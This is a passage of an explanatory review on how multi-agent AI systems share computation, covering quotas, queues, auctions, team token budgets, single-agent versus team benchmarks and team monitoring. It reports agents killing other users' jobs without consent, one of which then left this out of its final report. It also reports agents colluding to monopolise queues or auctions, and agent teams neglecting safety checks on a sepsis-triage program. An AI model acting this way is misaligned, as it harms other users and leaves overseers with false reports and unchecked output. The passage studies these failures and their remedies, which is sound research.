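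The experiment had few runs, and the server's rule caused much of the waste. If the server had divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests, five agents asking for 8 would each have received 4. Still, the experiment suggests that telling agents to respect a limit is less reliable than enforcing one, as Huang and colleagues also concluded.

Agents that share a server may also share the bill for it. Suppose three firms buy computing credits together and split the bill equally. A prediction uses 3 credits and is worth 2 credits to the firm whose agent runs it. That firm pays for only 1 of the 3 credits, so its agent runs the prediction. If all three agents do this, each firm pays for 3 credits and gets predictions worth 2.

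Who can prevent this depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three kinds of deployment. A single organisation that governs every agent could limit how much computation each one uses. Under what they call federated governance, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole system. The three firms would be in this position, so they would have to agree either to limit their agents' computation or to bill each firm for what it uses. In an open environment with no central authority, there may be nobody to enforce either arrangement.

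### Quotas and queues

A quota gives each agent a fixed amount of computation. With a limit of 4 units each, agents could not overload Huang and colleagues' server. In the contest with ten agents, a limit of 2 each would cut total computation from 90 to 20 and raise what each agent keeps from 1 to 8. An agent with a quota has to predict its own needs, but not its rivals' demand.

Equal quotas waste capacity when one agent needs 6 units and another needs 2, and they let a firm get more computation by registering more agents. If quotas instead depend on what agents say they need, rival agents have a reason to exaggerate, unlike agents that share a goal.

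In *Singularity-Bench*, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 combined turn-taking, reserved capacity and tighter limits on simultaneous requests. Its score rose about 8%, from 0.4907 to 0.5305, but the agent made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. With reservations, a program that failed to start also kept its reserved memory until the agent explicitly released it, so repeated attempts made the shortage worse.

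Agents may also ignore other users' claims on a resource. *ClashBench* (2026) describes a Qwen3.6 agent that needed a processor two other users were using to train models. The agent killed both training programs, completed its own task, and did not mention killing them in its final report. In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget task, agents running GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so judging agents only by the group's total output could encourage it.

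A queue serves agents in order, so an agent has to predict how long the line will be. Agents spend time waiting for their turn, and that time goes to no one else. This is why the robots gain nothing when they send nine requests a minute. If agents can also change the order of the queue, they have a reason to predict who will return a favour.

Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents, A, B and C, sharing one processor. Each had a six-hour job to run, followed by a four-hour job. Processor time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first job at the low price, and earned $500 for completing it. The second job would cost $600 at the high price, so an agent could afford it only during the cheap hours. An agent that had just finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue by going to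 the back itself.

In four of six trials, A moved C to the front, but never B. When the move was free, A and C tended to help each other and use all 20 cheap hours, so B couldn't finish. When the move cost $80, A finished both jobs but C finished only one. Huang and colleagues reported that the fee made monopolisation less common. But it also reduced the number of agents that finished from two to one. If all three had kept to the original order, their first jobs would have used 18 of the cheap hours and nobody could have finished. The alliance was unfair to B, but no schedule would have let more than two agents finish.

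### Prices in place of rivals

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed running computer systems as markets, in which the owners of machines charge programs for processor time and storage, and the programs pass these costs on to whomever they serve. Prices rise with demand, so they reflect how much everyone else wants a resource. A program can then decide whether a computation is worthwhile by comparing its price with the value of the result, without modelling the other users. *Some Economics of the Internet* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1992) described a similar way to price congestion on computer networks.

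The right fee for a prediction on the robots' server would equal the value of the 0.68 minutes of delay that a request causes others. It would cut demand from 9 requests a minute to 6.8. Each robot would still gain nothing from a prediction after paying the fee. But while waiting time is lost, the owner could return the fees to the fleet in equal shares. To set the right fee, the owner has to know what predictions are worth to the robots.

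A price gives agents something new to predict. If computation is cheap at night, agents may postpone their work until then and create a new peak, like the agents that all switched to the emptier server. An agent that buys enough to move the price also has to consider how others will respond.

Charging for computation takes computation too. *Markets and Computation* acknowledges that for small enough transactions, the overhead of accounting and negotiation would outweigh the benefits. It therefore predicts that small programs will group into "firms" that mostly allocate resources internally without prices. A short forecast of what one rival will do might well be too small to price separately.

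### Auctioning processor time

An auction can find a price for computation without anyone knowing beforehand what it is worth. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed auctioning processor time. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built a working system of this kind, *Spawn*, on a network of office workstations. The team included Huberman and Kephart, who had worked with Hogg on computational ecosystems.

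Each idle workstation in Spawn sold its time in slices, typically of 60 seconds, through Vickrey auctions. Users' applications received a steady flow of money and divided it among their subtasks, which placed the bids. An application could spread to more machines when prices were low and had to shrink when they rose. Bidders needed the prices on a few neighbouring machines and the time when the next slice would become available, but not the identities of other bidders.

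Running the market reduced the amount of useful work by about 10%, or 7.6% with time slices of two minutes. Applications received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulation with 64 machines, applications with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. Average prices were also close to the expected level. When three applications had a combined 6 cents per second to spend on six machines, the price should have been 1 cent per second on each, and the measured average was 0.98. When a new application doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few rounds of auctions.

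On a single machine, prices were less stable. Waldspurger and colleagues examined three bidders who received $1, $2 and $3 per auction and kept whatever they didn't spend. The price averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8. An agent that could forecast these swings could wait for a cheap round, so agents would again need to predict their rivals.

Waldspurger and colleagues therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing each machine's time in proportion to funding. This is the same rule as in the contest, with processor time as the prize. If agents can use their money for other things, they have the same reason to outspend each other, but the money goes to the machine's owner instead of being used up in computation. An agent choosing how much to spend needs to predict only the others' total spending, not what each of them will do.

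Spawn could also be open to collusion. An application could list others as "friendly" so that its own subtasks wouldn't drive up the price by bidding against each other. If two rival users listed each other as friendly and no one else bid, one who bid $10 against the other's $8 would pay nothing instead of $8. Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to protect the system against cheating or forged money. Their tests used programs with simple bidding rules, so the results show that a market can divide processor time reasonably well, but they don't show that it would withstand agents trying to outwit it.

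### Auctioning the next turn

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, auctioned the right to act next instead of processor time. Their agents all use the same language model but have different prompts. Each step of a task works as follows:

1. Every agent checks whether the situation meets its own condition for acting.
2. Of the agents whose conditions are met, the one with the highest bid acts.
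3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the system.

The last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the result. Suppose a planner bids 3, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and the reward is 10. The planner gains 2, the solver 1 and the checker 4. If the answer is wrong and earns nothing, the checker loses 6. Between tasks, agents pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. The system adds altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

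These agents don't have to predict prices, because they don't choose their bids. The system sets a new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes it. The new agent therefore wins at least one turn, and then goes bankrupt if its turns bring in less than it bids. Qi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid comes close to what a turn is worth. Trial and error over many tasks replaces the modelling each agent would otherwise have to do.

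On mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run but reached only 43.9% on average. A single unrestricted agent scored 51.9%. On financial questions, the system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. Its average fell to 48.0% without the auction and to 26.0% without the corrected versions of failed agents, so most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from replacing failed agents rather than from the auction.

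Fixed bids protect the system from some kinds of gaming. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model set bids and tying bids to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They cite Eric Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, but a group of colluding agents can survive even if some members overbid, because payments within the group cancel out. The group lasts as long as it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out, and it may become a monopoly. In an open market, the rule for new agents would also be easy to exploit, because anyone who kept registering new agents would keep winning turns.

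The auction doesn't limit how much computation the agents use. Every agent has to run the language model to check whether it may bid. With 20 agents, the model runs 20 times before one of them can act. If they all drew on one pool of computation, choosing who acts next could use more of it than the action itself.

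## How should a team split a fixed budget between the task and each other?

Agents that share a goal have to decide how much of their computation to spend on the task and how much on modelling each other. They don't need a market to divide it, because they have no reason to outbid each other.

Team-mates spend computation on each other mainly by exchanging messages, tracking each other's progress, predicting what the others will do next, and checking finished work. Predictions can be shallow, because partners need compatible orders of theory of mind rather than high ones, but messages can use up a budget much faster.

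### How messages add up

Suppose a team has 10,000 tokens for a task. In each of four rounds, every agent writes a 50-token update and reads everyone else's. With n agents, each update takes 50 tokens to write and 50(n − 1) to read, or 50n in total. The team sends 4n updates, so it uses 200n^2 tokens on messages.

Alternatively, one agent can act as coordinator, sending a 50-token message to every other agent and receiving one of the same length from each in every round. This takes 800(n − 1) tokens.

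| Agents | Pairs of agents | Tokens on messages, everyone to everyone | Left per agent for the task | Tokens on messages, through a coordinator | Left per agent for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 800 | 4,600 | 800 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 6 | 3,200 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 15 | 7,200 | 467 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 12,800 | None | 5,600 | 550 |

An update is worth sending to everyone only if it improves the team's result more than spending another 50n tokens on the task would. Because the agents share a goal, the sender should count the tokens its readers spend as well as its own. The robots on the shared server had no reason to do this.

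Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured token use in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. Wu and colleagues call this team size optimal, but total token use kept rising as the team grew, so a team with a fixed total budget can't save tokens by growing to eight. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure how good the applications were.

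### One agent or several on the same budget

A single agent avoids these messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests whether that makes it better than a team with the same budget. Tran and Kiela used multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born. They ran the tests on Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

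The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while the teams had to divide it. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the team with roles, two agents tried to answer, a third collected facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls. In the debate, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

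| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, neither arrangement produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though by 10,000 tokens it led the team with roles by only 0.3 points. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. A single agent also told to analyse the question first matched debate or came within about three points of it.

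The comparison favoured the teams. The budget covered only "thinking tokens", the ones used for reasoning, so agents could read each other's messages without using it up. Teams could also use more of the budget, because it was only a cap. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used about 260 on average and the sequential team about 530. Even so, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the team did. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question.

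### What a message can and cannot add

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has C could always write the same messages to itself and answer from them as a team-mate would. If it makes the best possible use of C, it therefore does at least as well as the team.

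Real models don't use their context perfectly, especially when it is long or full of irrelevant text. Tran and Kiela imitated this by corrupting the context for Qwen3-30B at a budget of 1,000 tokens. The single agent still did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team did clearly better when they replaced or blanked out 70%. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences. A team therefore seems to help most when misleading text makes it hard for one chain of reasoning to stay on course, though this test covered only one model and one kind of team.

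The inequality also ignores the computation needed to use information. A long number contains all the information about its own factors, but an agent with little time is better off with a message that lists them. A message from a team-mate that has already done the work can therefore be valuable even though it adds no information in the theorem's sense. However, that work also uses part of the team's fixed budget.

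### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on longer tasks that require tools. The original study covered 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The latest version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a summary of the same name, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that the original study showed teamwork improves performance on tasks that agents can do in parallel and hurts performance on sequential ones.

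In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In an independent team, agents work alone, and another agent joins their outputs without comparing them. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
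| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Kim and colleagues also tested decentralised teams, whose members debate with each other, and hybrid teams, which combine a coordinator with direct messages between members. Decentralised teams did best on web research (35%) and office work (66%). No kind of team came close to a single agent at crafting. The best were hybrid teams, which reached 35%.

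The results differ so much because some tasks divide into useful separate jobs more easily than others. In the Minecraft logs, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe is immediate and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation while others studied company filings and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

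Kim and colleagues gave every system the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralised, 27.7 for centralised and 44.3 for hybrid teams. They report the extra turns as an overhead of 58% to 515%. The token budget works out at about 670 per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team.

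Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large team roughly triples the turns, which is close to the growth in the message example above. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but it is based on averages from much smaller teams.

Independent teams also failed more often than single agents, on an average of 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%. This difference is smaller than it appears from the paper's main figures, in which errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues' figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Centralised teams failed on an average of 53.7% of tasks and decentralised teams on 52.3%, so checking the work, through a coordinator or through debate between members, seems to have roughly cancelled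 out the harm from dividing it.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this result held up best in their statistical checks. Their full formula picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, but those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks. It was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a kind of task that wasn't used to fit it.

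### Reconciling the two comparisons

The two studies agree once the type of task is taken into account. In both multi-hop questions and crafting, each step needs the result of the one before, and dividing such work gave little benefit in either study. The large gain came from financial analysis, where agents could gather different evidence at the same time. The data processing inequality doesn't apply there because it assumes that the messages come from what the single agent already has, whereas an agent that searches company filings can send its teammates information they haven't seen.

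The studies also held different things constant. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens and gave every system the same text. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens and access to tools, so how a system spread its searches could affect what it learned. Their budget probably left out much of the reading too. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents but had only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies they used nearly five times as many tokens in total. If reading had counted towards the budget in both studies, the teams would probably have done worse.

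A team with a fixed budget should split work among its agents when the parts don't depend on each other, especially if one agent couldn't find or keep track of all the evidence. It should usually give the whole budget to one agent when the work is a chain of dependent steps that fits in that agent's context.

### Watching only some team-mates

When a task does need several agents, they can save effort by attending to each other selectively. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied this with simulated helicopter pilots. A scout and two attackers were supposed to fly to a meeting point, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead. In one run, a faulty sensor made an attacker miss the point and fly on with the scout. In another, an attacker didn't receive the scout's message and waited behind indefinitely. The pilots noticed neither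 failure because each took silence to mean all was well.

Constant messages would have been impractical because they take up capacity and the radio sometimes failed. Kaminka and Tambe instead had agents infer each other's plans from their behaviour. If one attacker lands and the other flies on, an observer can tell that they aren't following the same plan without knowing what either plan is.

They proved that a single monitor watching the whole team must either miss some of these disagreements or raise false alarms, even if it tracks several possible plans for each agent. If the members monitor each other, they can catch every disagreement without false alarms. Each member needs only one guess, which may be wrong, about what a team-mate is doing, and needs to watch only certain key agents. In the helicopter example, an attacker learns little from watching the scout, because the scout flies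 forward both before and after the meeting point, but much more from watching the other attacker, which should land.

### Knowing when the others will stop

Team-mates also have to decide when to stop thinking. Zilberstein and Carlin (2010) point out in *Bounded Rationality in Multiagent Systems Using Decentralized Metareasoning* that the usual methods for deciding this assume a single decision-maker. In *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011), each agent works on part of a problem and can continue, stop, check its own progress or check everyone's. Both kinds of check lower the team's payoff, and all the agents stop if any one of them does.

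Carlin and Zilberstein warn that a simple approach, in which each agent assumes that the others will always continue, can work badly. Suppose two agents each plan half of a delivery route. Each half is equally likely to be good or poor, and each agent can see only its own. If both halves are poor, another minute of planning gains the team 3. Otherwise, the delay loses it 4.

An agent with a poor half expects to gain (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 by continuing, so it stops. An agent with a good half stops too, so the team never uses the extra minute for planning. The team would do better if each agent stopped only when its own half was good. An agent with a poor half could then safely continue, because a team-mate with a good half would stop them both. The team would use the extra minute only when both halves were poor, for an average gain of 0.75. Checking everyone's progress would identify the same cases,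 so it adds no further gain once the agents know each other's stopping rules.

Finding good rules can take a lot of computation. Carlin and Zilberstein proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed number of agents that can check their own progress without penalty and never communicate. But the designer can work out the rules before the task begins, as with the bounded-optimal programs described earlier.

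### Scheduling agents and dividing tokens

Some recent methods leave these decisions to a central scheduler. In *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (Dubey, 2026), the scheduler activates agents in the order they need each other's results. Active agents receive everything the team has written, while the rest receive a summary about 12% as long. Dubey reports that this uses 27.3% fewer tokens on average and lowers performance by about two points.

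The theory behind the method is less convincing. If f is the share of agents active at any time and α is the length of a summary relative to the full text, the formula for the saving is

(1 − α)(1 − f)

In a coding test with α = 0.12 and f = 0.083, the formula predicts a saving of 81%, but the measured saving was 34.8%. Dubey claims that scheduling saves tokens independently of the summaries, yet the formula gives no saving when α = 1. Dubey also claims that an agent starts too early in at most 0.3% of cases per link and cycle, but the paper's own figures give a limit of about 20%.

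*Focus Is All You Need* (Fan, Xu and Yuan, 2026) scores each agent by its relevance to the goal and its position in the workflow. The system skips agents with low scores and sends the others to stronger or weaker models. It is also meant to divide tokens according to the scores, but the formula hardly distinguishes between agents. If one of nine agents scores 0.5 and the others score 0.0625 each, the first has eight times the score of each of the others but gets only about 1.5 times as many tokens.

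Compared with running all nine agents in a fixed order, the system activated 28% fewer agents on coding tasks and 19% fewer on questions, and reduced the agents' combined running time by 56% and 50% respectively. It also solved seven of eight coding tasks instead of five. But it used more tokens in total, 11,059 per coding task instead of 4,572, because the agents read much more while writing less. Fan and colleagues argue that this is still cheaper, since a written token costs six times as much as a read one. At that ratio, and with the same prices for every model, the saving is about 13% on coding and 15% on questions, but a team with a fixed token budget would be worse off.

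The test used only 16 tasks, with one run of each. When Fan and colleagues removed the relevance score, the system solved all eight coding tasks, though it did worse on the questions. The results therefore don't show that dividing effort by relevance is what helped.

### What happens when nobody checks

A team can also spend too little on checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that behave well alone can act in misaligned ways as a team (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause using five of Anthropic's Claude models (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

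In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brought the average to $1,445. Either a single agent did the whole job and chose the balance between the two goals, or a manager divided the job among eight coders.

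With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. But when agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model with a small gap on one task may still be unsafe to use in teams on another.

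Coders in teams tended to keep to their own parts of the program. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when each person in a group leaves it to someone else to act.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another was a safety document that set out the requirements before the manager divided the work. The table shows how much each arrangement increased the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm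 and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the lead's benefit came with more checking and fixing. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably made each coder more cautious. Only the combination worked reliably across models. The gain from group chat could have been chance. Reviewing each coder's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably help either.

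The evidence that neglect explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that a lead helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how each run had turned out, so it may have labelled more behaviour as neglect in the runs that ended badly. On the news task, checking and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A lead also helped when teams running Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

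Kaminka and Tambe's pilots could share the monitoring because they were programmed to do it. Agents built on language models have to decide for themselves whether to check, so it helps to make one of them responsible. This can also save effort, because a lead that runs the finished program tests all eight parts together. Eight separate reviews take more reading and can still miss a fault that appears only when the parts are combined.
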